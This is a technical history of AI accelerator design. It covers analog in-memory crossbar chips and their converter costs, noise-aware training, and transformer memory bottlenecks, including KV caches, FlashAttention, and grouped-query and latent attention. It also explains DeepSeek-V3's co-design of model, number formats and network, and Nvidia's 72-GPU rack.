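The rest of a chip is digital, so a crossbar needs digital-to-analog converters for its inputs and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) for its outputs. ADCs use more energy as their precision increases, because each extra bit doubles the number of levels they have to distinguish. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues gave an early account of the chip they published in 2022 in *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021). The energy they measured per conversion grew exponentially with the number of output bits. Their circuit removed the collected charge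 in small equal steps and counted up to 128 of them. The 2022 version halves the step each time, as in a binary search, and needs far fewer steps.

Adding up a whole column requires high precision. With 128 rows, 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the sum can reach 128 × 255 × 15 = 489,600, so an exact result takes 19 bits, far more than a small, fast ADC can provide.

Shafiee, Nag and colleagues (2016), in *ISAAC*, designed a complete accelerator around this problem. It works with 16-bit numbers but splits them into small parts:

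1. Each 16-bit weight occupies eight memristors in neighboring columns, with 2 bits in each.
2. The inputs enter one bit at a time, in 16 steps of 100 nanoseconds.
3. In each step, a column's sum is at most 128 × 1 × 3 = 384, which takes 9 bits. Storing the weights of some columns in inverted form reduces this to 8.
4. Digital circuits shift the partial results to the right positions and add them up.

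The design uses lower-precision ADCs but needs more columns and more steps. Each crossbar belongs permanently to one layer of the network, and the next layer starts as soon as it has enough inputs, so the layers work at the same time.

Earlier papers had described crossbars that multiply, but ISAAC included the buffers, converters and connections of a full chip. This allowed a comparison with DaDianNao, a digital successor to DianNao that keeps its weights in DRAM on the chip. ISAAC had 14.8 times the throughput, used 5.5 times less energy, and did 7.5 times as much computation per unit of area, but it drew about three times as much power per unit of area.

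These results came from models rather than a chip, and they covered only inference. Shafiee and colleagues also chose networks without a normalization step that crossbars handle badly. AlexNet used that step, but newer networks had dropped it.

Even after the splitting, ISAAC's ADCs took 58% of the power and 31% of the area of each tile, the unit that the chip repeats. *Switched by Input* (2016) likewise reports that converters consume most of the area and energy in resistive-memory designs. Making the memory cells more efficient therefore does little to reduce such a chip's total energy use. Part of the ISAAC team proposed a successor in *Newton* (Nag, Shafiee and colleagues, 2018) and named the ADCs first among the shortcomings of resistive-memory accelerators.

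### Training networks to tolerate noise

A network that works well in software can fail on a crossbar because the crossbar stores its weights with small errors. The usual remedy is hardware-aware training, which simulates these errors while the network learns. Before each forward pass, the program adds random noise to the weights, typically around 10% of the largest weight. It calculates the corrections with the noisy weights but applies them to the clean ones. Over many passes, the network learns weights that still work when each is slightly off. Wan and colleagues found that weights trained this way are more evenly spread, so the outputs depend less on a few large ones.

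In simulations, Wan and colleagues found that adding noise during training raised one image classifier's accuracy from 25.3% to 86.0%. Training with more noise than the chip has can work even better. When the test had 10% noise, training with 20% worked best.

In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) used this kind of training for a network with 361,722 weights, each stored on two phase-change devices. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test that uses small photographs in ten categories, stayed above 93.5% for a day, according to StorageNewsletter's *R&D* (2020). They compensated for drift by adjusting the constants the network already uses to rescale its layers.

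On the chip, however, Wan and colleagues' classifier was only 83.7% accurate. Their simulation had left out effects such as the voltage lost along the wires when many devices conduct at once. They recovered two percentage points by programming one layer at a time, measuring its outputs and retraining the remaining layers in software to compensate. A manufacturer would have to repeat this process for every chip, since no two have the same errors.

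### From memristor arrays to complete networks

Early demonstrations relied on other equipment for much of the work. In 2019 the University of Michigan's *First programmable memristor computer aims to bring AI processing down* announced a chip that included converters and a digital processor, but only about 5,800 memristors. A year later, a team at Tsinghua University ran a five-layer convolutional network on eight arrays of 2,048 memristors each and recognized more than 96% of handwritten digits. Le Gallo and colleagues count this among the experiments that performed conversions and activation functions off the chip, and note that the network had to be retrained to suit the hardware.

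NeuRRAM, the 2022 chip of Wan and colleagues, put the converters and activation functions on the same chip as 3 million resistive devices. Most earlier designs measured the current from each column. With many rows active, this current is large and needs large transistors, so several columns have to share a converter. NeuRRAM instead leaves the output wire unconnected until its voltage settles at

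Vⱼ = (V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + …) / (G₁ⱼ + G₂ⱼ + …)

The chip reads this voltage with a small circuit. The sum of the conductances is known in advance, so multiplying the voltage by this sum gives the dot product.

In August 2023, IBM published papers on two phase-change chips. One was the 64-core chip of Le Gallo and colleagues. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the other, which has 34 larger arrays. It can send results between arrays as pulses of varying length instead of digital numbers, which avoids some conversions.

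| | NeuRRAM | IBM's 64-core chip | IBM's speech chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held | 1.6 million | 4.2 million | Up to 17.8 million; 45 million on five chips |
| Devices per weight | 2 | 4 | About 3 on average |
| Precision | 3- or 4-bit inputs; weights comparable to 4-bit ones | 8-bit inputs; weights comparable to 3- or 4-bit ones | 8-bit inputs; analog weights |
| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | Transcribing speech |
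| Result in software | 87.0% correct, with 4-bit weights | 93.67% correct | 7.45% of words wrong |
| Result on the chip | 85.7% correct | 92.81% correct | 9.26% of words wrong |
| TOPS/W | 16 | 2.48 | Up to 12.4 |
| Work done off the chip | Buffering, adding partial sums, pooling | Pooling, moving data between layers | One small layer, activation functions, other vector arithmetic |

The 64-core chip lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Le Gallo and colleagues measured all their accuracies in the chip's slower, more precise mode, which achieves 2.48 TOPS/W. The faster, less precise mode reads positive and negative values together and achieves 9.76 TOPS/W.

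The speech network is more relevant to industry because it comes from MLPerf, a standard set of benchmarks. Ambrogio and colleagues loaded its published weights without retraining them for the hardware. A sensitive first layer caused much of the error. To reduce that error, they spread the layer's weights over more rows, so that the signal grew faster than the random noise. The network still missed the benchmark's accuracy target, which allows 8.38% of words to be wrong. In a run without the extra rows, a week of drift added only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate.

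The researchers ran the test recordings through the five speech chips one at a time, saving each chip's results and feeding them to the next. They estimate that a complete system, including simulated digital circuits, would achieve 6.7 TOPS/W. They put this at 14 times the energy efficiency of the best MLPerf entry, but the comparison sets a partly simulated system against finished products.

### Comparison with digital chips

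Efficiency figures for analog chips often leave out much of the energy the chips use. The 2.48 TOPS/W figure for IBM's 64-core chip covers only the arrays and their converters. For one layer of the image classifier, Le Gallo and colleagues also measured the energy used by the digital processing and the links between cores. That layer, which has 2,016 × 224 weights, used 1.51 microjoules per input, or about 0.6 TOPS/W. Google's first TPU, made with an older manufacturing process, reached about 2 TOPS/W on its best network.

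Comparisons between analog chips also depend on the test. In 2021 Wan and colleagues reported that NeuRRAM's energy-delay product, the energy of a calculation times its duration, was 5 to 8 times lower than that of earlier resistive chips. In the 2022 paper, which used a smaller matrix, it was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower.

*Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) surveyed accelerators made from new devices and found that they generally performed worse than digital ones, with no trend of improvement. It attributes this partly to where researchers start. Computer architects start from a problem and look for suitable technology, while device physicists start from a material and end up with "a solution looking for a problem". The chips of 2022 and 2023 were much better than those in the survey, but the criticism still applies to some extent.

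The analog chips have an advantage when inputs arrive one at a time. The first TPU's memory would have limited it to about 0.07 TOPS on a single input vector, whereas a crossbar needs no batch. But a digital chip can also avoid DRAM if the network fits in its SRAM, and 4.2 million 4-bit weights take only 2 megabytes.

The case for new devices therefore depends on their storing many more weights than SRAM can in the same area, which the 64-core chip did not do. According to figures listed by Le Gallo and colleagues, it stores about 29,000 weights per square millimeter. An analog chip based on SRAM stores about 48,000 at 4 bits each, though it needs a separate memory for the rest of a large network. A chip based on flash, the oldest of the candidate devices, stores about 420,000. Le Gallo and colleagues write that phase-change memory must become denser to compete with digital chips, and suggest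 packing the devices more closely or stacking them in layers. Even IBM's speech chip holds at most 17.8 million weights, so storing GPT-3 would take almost 10,000 such chips.

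## 2017 to 2024: transformers make memory the limit

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Most of a transformer's weights are in ordinary layers, which Tensor Cores and TPUs handle well. Its distinctive part is attention, which combines information from different tokens (words or word fragments). Attention created two memory problems. When a model reads a long text, attention produces a table of intermediate numbers that grows with the square of the text's length. When the model writes, the chip has to reread a growing store of earlier results for each new token.

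### How attention works

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each typically 64 to 128 numbers long. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the average of all the values with these weights. If the queries, keys and values of N tokens form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and each row has d numbers, then

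S = QKᵀ/√d,  P = softmax(S),  O = PV

The layer does this in several "heads" at once, each with its own queries. Language models leave out the scores for later tokens, so each token depends only on the ones before it.

The score matrix S has N × N entries. For a text of 131,072 tokens, usually called a 128K context, the scores of a single head take 34 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For a 4,096-token input, the two products in attention take about 7% as many operations as all its weight matrices together. At 128K, they take about twice as many operations as the weight matrices.

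### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

During prefill, the model can process the queries of the whole prompt together. During decode, it has to compare each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. Those keys and values do not change, so the program stores them in a KV cache instead of calculating them again. The cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × d × tokens × bytes per number

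where the 2 stands for keys and values. Llama 3 8B has eight sets of keys and values per layer, with d = 128, so each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A 4,096-token context takes 0.54 gigabytes and a 128K one takes 17.2.

The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOPS and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which puts the corner of its roofline at 295 operations per byte. Llama 3 8B's weights take 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Without attention, the times are as follows:

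| Llama 3 8B on an H100 | Prefill, 4,096 tokens | Decode, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66 trillion | 16 billion |
| Time for the arithmetic | 66 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Time to read the weights | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms |

Prefill is compute-bound. In decode, the arithmetic takes about 0.3% as long as reading the weights, so the speed for one user cannot exceed

3,350 GB per second ÷ 16 GB per token ≈ 209 tokens per second

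Faster multipliers would not raise this limit. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, measured the same effect on an Intel CPU with two older models, BERT-Base and GPT-2. Both have similar dimensions and need about the same number of operations for a text of a given length. But GPT-2, which generates tokens one by one, took much longer than BERT, which processes them all at once.

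### What batching changes

A server can read the weights once and use them for many users. It also has to read each user's KV cache, and this adds up. The following table gives the resulting upper limits for Llama 3 8B on an H100. (The first Llama 3 models could not read 128K tokens, but version 3.1, with the same dimensions, can.)

| Users and context | Weights read | Caches read | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
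|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 4K | 16 GB | 0.5 GB | 4.9 ms | 203 | 203 |
| 64 users, 4K | 16 GB | 34.4 GB | 15.0 ms | 67 | 4,257 |
| 1 user, 128K | 16 GB | 17.2 GB | 9.9 ms | 101 | 101 |
| 3 users, 128K | 16 GB | 51.5 GB | 20.2 ms | 50 | 149 |

With short contexts, serving 64 users at once produces 21 times as much total output as serving one, although each user waits three times as long for a token. With long contexts, serving three users produces only about 1.5 times as much as serving one, and the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory have little room for more users.

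Batching does not help with the caches because each user's keys and values are different. In Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each stored number, and each head does one multiplication and one addition with it. The number takes 2 bytes, so attention does 4 operations per byte, whether the batch has one user or a hundred. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) therefore describes attention during decode as memory-bound at any batch size.

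Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, had derived this before long contexts were common. For a transformer whose heads all have their own keys and values, the memory traffic per operation is proportional to

n/d′ + 1/b

where n is the number of tokens, d′ is the length of the model's token vectors and b is the batch size. The weights account for 1/b, which shrinks as the batch grows. The caches account for n/d′, which only a shorter text or a different model can reduce.

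### FlashAttention

A simple program for attention uses three kernels. The first calculates the score matrix S and writes it to main memory, the second reads S and writes its softmax, P, and the third reads P and multiplies it by the value matrix V. Softmax does only a few operations per number, so it is memory-bound. Researchers had proposed many approximations of attention that skip part of the arithmetic, but Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) observed in *FlashAttention* that these often saved no time because their designers had ignored memory traffic. FlashAttention calculates exact attention in a single kernel that never writes S or P to main memory.

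Softmax makes this difficult because it needs a whole row of scores. It needs their total, and in practice also the largest score. The exponential of 12 is already too large for FP16, and that of 89 is too large for FP32, so programs first subtract the largest score from all the others, which leaves the result unchanged. FlashAttention goes through each row in blocks and corrects its earlier sums whenever it finds a larger score:

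1. The kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into SRAM.
2. It calculates the scores for these blocks and keeps them on the chip.
3. For each query, it updates a running maximum. If the maximum has risen, it scales down the running sum and the unfinished output to match.
4. It subtracts the maximum from the new scores and takes their exponentials. It adds these to the running sum, and adds the values, weighted by them, to the output.
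5. It discards the scores and continues with the next block. Dividing the output by the running sum gives the final result. (The 2022 program divided after every block, while later versions do so once at the end.)

Take a query with the scores 1, 3, 5 and 4, and let the corresponding values be the single numbers 8, 2, 6 and 4. With blocks of two, and with powers of 2 instead of e to keep the numbers simple, the kernel calculates:

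| | Maximum | Running sum | Unfinished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 4 |
| Correction: multiply by 2³⁻⁵ = 0.25 | 5 | 0.3125 | 1 |
| Second block | 5 | 0.3125 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.8125 | 1 + 1 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 9 |

The result is 9/1.8125, or about 4.97. Calculating the whole row at once gives 288/58, which is the same number.

Training needs P again in the backward pass. FlashAttention saves only the maximum and sum for each row and recalculates the scores from Q and K. Programmers had long used recalculation to save memory at the cost of speed, but here it also saves time. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100, using the attention of GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens:

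| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The FlashAttention kernel does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but is 5.7 times as fast. The gain for a complete model depends on how much of its time goes to attention. Training GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with FlashAttention and 4.7 with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, with the same accuracy. BERT-large, trained on texts of 512 tokens, trained only about 15% faster. FlashAttention also made longer contexts practical. With a context of 4,096 tokens, GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM with 1,024, and its perplexity improved from 18.2 to 17.5.

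FlashAttention's memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its memory traffic still grows with the square of the length. The traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where N is the length of the text, d is the dimension of each attention head and M is the size of the SRAM, so doubling the SRAM halves the traffic. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better for every size of SRAM. They also warned that each variant of attention needed its own low-level kernel, which might not work on another type of GPU.

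### A new version for each GPU

The first FlashAttention reached only 25% to 40% of the A100's peak speed, whereas good matrix multiplication kernels reach 80% to 90%. Dao (2023) pointed out in *FlashAttention-2* that an operation outside the Tensor Cores takes 16 times as long on an A100 as one inside them. Version 2 therefore does fewer divisions and corrections. It also splits a single long text among more of the chip's multiprocessors. It was about twice as fast as the first version and reached 50% to 73% of the peak.

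FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. The H100's Tensor Cores can run at the same time as its other circuits, but FlashAttention-2 left them idle during the softmax. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) alternates two groups of threads, so that the Tensor Cores multiply for one group while the other calculates exponentials. With this and other changes, it reached up to 740 teraFLOPS, or 75% of the peak.

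Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, shifted the bottleneck again. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, an H100 multiprocessor needs 2,048 clock cycles for the matrix products and 1,024 for the exponentials. The Blackwell B200 has Tensor Cores that are twice as fast per cycle, but the circuit for exponentials is unchanged, so both steps take 1,024 cycles. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, made two changes to the softmax:

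- **Exponentials in software.** The kernel calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which it writes directly into the exponent bits, and a remainder, which it approximates with a short polynomial. The polynomial is about 600 times less accurate than the hardware circuit, but rounding to bfloat16 hides nearly all of the difference.
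- **Fewer corrections.** The kernel corrects its sums only if the maximum has risen enough to change them by a factor of more than 256. In the example above, it would keep 3 as the reference and give the second block the weights 4 and 2. The output would be 36 and the sum 7.25, which again gives 4.97.

FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 teraFLOPS on the B200, 71% of the chip's peak, and is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN. By September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah had gained another 7.3% on average, partly by fixing the reference value in advance where this is safe (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*).

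Nvidia also changed the hardware. It says Rubin calculates 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as the first Blackwell chips. Rubin can also apply 2:4 sparsity to the attention scores before the softmax, which reduces computation but makes the result approximate.

Recent kernels use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which speed up the matrix products and leave even less time for the other steps. Training with these formats is more complicated, as *FLAMIA* (2026) describes, because Blackwell's block-scaled instructions require numbers that share a scale factor to lie along the direction in which the products are summed. In attention training, each matrix is used in two products that sum along different directions, so a program would normally need two converted copies. *FLAMIA* avoids this by sharing one scale among 32 tokens across the full length of a head. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*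 (2026) finds that the main obstacle to overlapping the steps is competition for tensor memory, the scratchpad that Blackwell added for Tensor Core results, and suggests that future chips provide another place to store the scores.

A kernel may not even suit every chip of one generation. *MpFA* (2026) notes that kernels for consumer Blackwell cards cannot fully use the data-center chips, which move data differently. The need for chip-specific kernels makes it harder for researchers to try new kinds of attention. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, includes FlexAttention, which generates kernels for them. Its developers found that on Blackwell these kernels were much slower than hand-tuned ones, because the language FlexAttention was written in could not express the necessary techniques. They have since connected it to FlashAttention-4.

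### Sharing keys and values between heads

FlashAttention does little for the KV cache. A new token has only one small row of scores, but the chip still has to read every stored key and value, so researchers changed the model.

Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads share one set of keys and values, which divides the size of the cache by the number of heads. In a translation model with eight heads, this cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds on a Google TPU. Training was hardly faster, since it processes all tokens at once. The translation score fell slightly, from 26.7 to 26.5. A model with only one head also had a small cache, but scored 25.8.

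Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, trained several models from scratch with a single set of keys and values shared by all heads. The models were unstable and failed completely when fine-tuned on long texts. The researchers instead proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set. They converted an existing model, T5-XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training it further, using 5% of the original computation.

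| T5-XXL | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Eight groups gave nearly all of the speed with almost no loss of quality. Groups also suit models too large for one chip. Engineers usually divide such a model's heads among several chips, and if all the heads share one set of keys and values, every chip needs a copy. With eight groups, each of eight chips can hold a different set.

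Meta used grouped-query attention in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and in all of Llama 3. The table gives cache sizes for one user with 16-bit numbers. Most of the sizes come from Patel and Singh, and the two alternatives for Llama 3 70B follow from the formula above. Some of these models cannot read 128K tokens, so their values in the last column only show how the cache would grow.

| Model | Query heads per key-value set | Weights | Cache at 4K | Cache at 128K |
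|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 350 GB | 19.3 GB | 618 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 13.4 GB | 2.1 GB | 68.7 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 16 GB | 0.54 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3 70B, if heads shared nothing | 1 | | 10.7 GB | 344 GB |
| Llama 3 70B, as built | 8 | 140 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |
| Llama 3 70B, with one shared set | 64 | | 0.17 GB | 5.4 GB |

Sharing keys and values also lets the chip use each number it reads for more heads, so Llama 3 70B does 8 operations per byte of cache instead of 1. That is still far below the H100's 295 operations per byte. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reduced the cache further by storing compressed keys and values.

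### Arithmetic against bandwidth

Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over 20 years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed tripled, while DRAM bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000 times, DRAM bandwidth about 100 times and link bandwidth about 30 times. Some of the gain in arithmetic speed came from using fewer bits per number, which also reduces the amount of data to move. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32 to 16 bits with a more than tenfold increase in speed.

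At a fixed 16 bits, Nvidia's data-center GPUs show a much smaller gap, and it has recently narrowed:

| GPU | 16-bit peak (teraFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | up to 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | about 8 | about 280 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

Nvidia first announced a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, but the table uses the lower official figure that had replaced it by November 2026. From the V100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 21-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed 32-fold. HBM has improved faster than DRAM did in the longer comparison. But Nvidia has put much of its effort into shorter number formats, and lists Rubin at up to 50 petaFLOPS for 4-bit numbers, 400 times the V100's 16-bit speed. Rubin's memory can deliver 4-bit numbers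 about 85 times as fast as the V100's could deliver 16-bit ones. By this measure, a program has to use each number it loads nearly five times as often as in 2017 to keep the chip busy.

Decode cannot do that for a single user, so its speed follows memory bandwidth. The limit for Llama 3 8B with a 4K context rises from 203 tokens per second on an H100 to about 1,160 on Rubin, in line with memory bandwidth rather than Tensor Core speed. Larger models also depend on the links between chips, which improved most slowly in Gholami and colleagues' comparison. In 16-bit form, the weights of Llama 3 70B alone take 140 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two H100s, which must exchange results in every layer for every token.

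## 2023 to 2025: models and whole racks are designed together

Llama 3 70B fits on two H100s, but other models soon needed far more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. Even storing them as 8-bit numbers would take nine H100s, with little room left for KV caches. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 GPUs, and with so many chips, the links between them can limit speed as much as memory bandwidth does. Engineers therefore extended co-design to the whole system, choosing the model, its number formats and the network together.

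### Dividing a model among chips

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, and large systems combine several of these methods. Each method puts a different load on the links between chips. The figures below are for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes in 16-bit form.

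- **Data parallelism:** each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The groups then add up their corrections for every weight. This is 140 gigabytes of data, but they exchange it only once per training step.
- **Tensor parallelism:** each chip holds a part of every matrix. The chips have to combine their partial results twice per layer, which means 160 exchanges of 16 kilobytes for each token. The next calculation usually has to wait for the exchange, so this method needs the fastest links.
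- **Pipeline parallelism:** each chip holds several consecutive layers and passes 16 kilobytes per token to the next chip. The traffic is light, but some chips are idle for part of each training step. The last chips wait at the start for data to reach them, and again at the end while the backward pass finishes on the first chips.
- **Expert parallelism:** each chip holds some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and receives only the tokens that use them.

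### Why experts need all-to-all links

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers consist of separate subnetworks called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts, and only those with the highest scores process the token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts per layer. Each token uses eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are used per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

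MoE reduces arithmetic but requires more communication between chips. The router's choices depend on the text, so a token on any chip may need an expert on any other. In every MoE layer, the chips send out their tokens' vectors in one "all-to-all" exchange and collect the results in another.

Zhao and colleagues estimate how far this limits decode. Suppose each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token's vector of about 7,000 numbers goes to nine experts in 8-bit form, and the results come back in 16-bit form. The traffic per layer is

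32 × 9 × 7,000 × (1 + 2) bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

InfiniBand, a common network for supercomputers, carries 50 gigabytes per second to each GPU, so this takes 121 microseconds. The program alternates between two groups of tokens, so one group's transfers overlap with the other's arithmetic. Each layer then takes at least 242 microseconds and the model's 61 layers take at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits ignore network delays, and with long contexts attention usually takes longer than the transfers.

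### Routing for slow links

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between the eight GPUs in a server, carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction on the H800, less than half the H100's rate. The InfiniBand links between servers run at a quarter of the H800's NVLink speed.

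DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it would have overloaded NVLink. It also changed the router to reduce traffic between servers, limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. If the 256 experts are split evenly across eight servers, a token's eight experts could all be on different servers, which would mean sending eight copies over InfiniBand. When several of the experts are on the same server, one copy is enough, because NVLink can forward it to the right GPUs. The four-server limit therefore halves the traffic in the worst case. If experts were chosen at random, a token would use 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter.

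Forwarding also uses computing capacity. During training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 multiprocessors handled communication instead of arithmetic.

### Compressed keys and values

To reduce the KV cache, DeepSeek used multi-head latent attention. The layer compresses each token's vector into a much shorter vector c and stores only c, instead of separate keys and values. A matrix Uₕ, learned in training, can turn c back into the key for head h, but the chip does not have to do this for every stored token. The score for a query q is

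qᵀ(Uₕc) = (Uₕᵀq)ᵀc

The chip can therefore multiply the new token's query by Uₕᵀ once and compare the result directly with the stored vectors. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

In DeepSeek-V3, c and a small extra key for the token's position together contain 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 70,272 bytes per token.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache at 128K |
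|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 68 GB |

The other two models use grouped-query attention. DeepSeek-V3's method also raises the arithmetic intensity of attention to about 240 operations per byte of cache, compared with 8 in Llama 3 70B, because all 128 heads use the same stored numbers. That is not far below the 295 operations the H100 can do for each byte it reads from memory, so decode makes much better use of the multipliers.

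### FP8 training on the H800

According to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model before DeepSeek-V3 had used FP8 for training. If a whole matrix shares one scale factor, a single very large entry can cause small entries to round to zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate factor for every 128 consecutive layer inputs and every 128 × 128 block of weights. In tests on models with 16 and 230 billion weights, the relative loss of accuracy compared with bfloat16 stayed below 0.25%.

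The H800 made this difficult in two ways. Its Tensor Cores have the same 13-bit limit on FP8 sums as the H100's. They align 32 products to the largest exponent before adding them, so if the largest product is 1,024, the last bit kept is worth 0.125, and a product of 0.1 is lost. The Tensor Cores also cannot apply different scale factors within one sum, so the program has to move partial sums to the ordinary arithmetic units for scaling, which takes time.

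DeepSeek also designed an 8-bit logarithmic format for data sent between chips. It was more accurate than both FP8 formats in tests on models with about 7 billion weights. But GPUs calculate logarithms and exponentials slowly, and converting the numbers added 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek did not use the format.

### A network in eight planes

With 64-port switches, a two-layer network can connect 2,048 GPUs. A three-layer network can connect 65,536, but it costs about $7,500 per GPU instead of $4,390. DeepSeek built eight separate two-layer networks, or planes, and connected one GPU in each server to each plane. This design can connect 16,384 GPUs at the two-layer price per GPU. Data bound for another plane first travels over NVLink to the GPU in the same server that is connected to that plane. DeepSeek-V3 trained at 272.8 billion tokens per day on this network and at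 272.5 billion on a conventional one.

### What DeepSeek asked hardware makers to change

Zhao and colleagues ended with a long list of requests. Later systems have met several of them, at least in part.

| Request | Later hardware |
|---|---|
| Apply scale factors inside the matrix unit | Met by Nvidia's Blackwell, for blocks of 16 or 32 values |
| Add up products in 32 bits, or let programmers choose the precision | Probably met by Blackwell |
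| Use separate circuits for communication | Met by Google's Ironwood |
| Combine the networks inside and outside the server | Partly met: NVLink now joins 72 GPUs, but larger systems still need a second network |
| Connect CPUs and GPUs with faster links | Met by Nvidia's GB200, which uses NVLink for this |
| Let one network card use several planes | Partly met: Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card supports four |
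| Detect silent errors in calculations | Partly met by self-tests in Ironwood's matrix units |

The second entry is uncertain because Nvidia describes Blackwell's sums as 32-bit, but it had said the same of Hopper's. For the third entry, Ironwood has small processors called SparseCores that exchange data while the matrix units keep working (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025, *Ironwood*). Other requests included hardware for compressing data in transit, better routing in Ethernet switches, and DRAM stacked on top of the processor.

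These matches do not mean DeepSeek influenced the designs. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared, and Zhao and colleagues cite Blackwell's block scaling as an example of what they want.

### Nvidia's 72-GPU rack

DeepSeek adapted its model to a scale-up domain of eight GPUs. A scale-up domain is a group of GPUs whose links are fast enough for them to work almost as one processor. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends this domain to a whole rack, with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to Nvidia, each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, and nine switch trays provide 144 ports each, exactly enough for all 1,296 connections. Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, 18 times as fast as the H800's connection to other servers.

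The links are copper cables, which work at this speed only over short distances, so the GPUs have to be close together. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* attributes the rack's lead in serving large MoE models to these direct connections, which let a program spread experts over dozens of GPUs without using a slower network. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, according to NVIDIA. DeepSeek-V3's weights would take up about 5% of this in 8-bit form, leaving room for more than a thousand key-value caches of 128K tokens each.

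The limit of 1,200 tokens per second is too high for this rack because it assumes one expert per GPU. With 72 GPUs, each has to hold three or four of the 256 experts in every layer and read more weights at each step. Nvidia's 2026 rack still has 72 GPUs but doubles each GPU's NVLink bandwidth, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA's Rubin Redefines the AI Factory* (2026).

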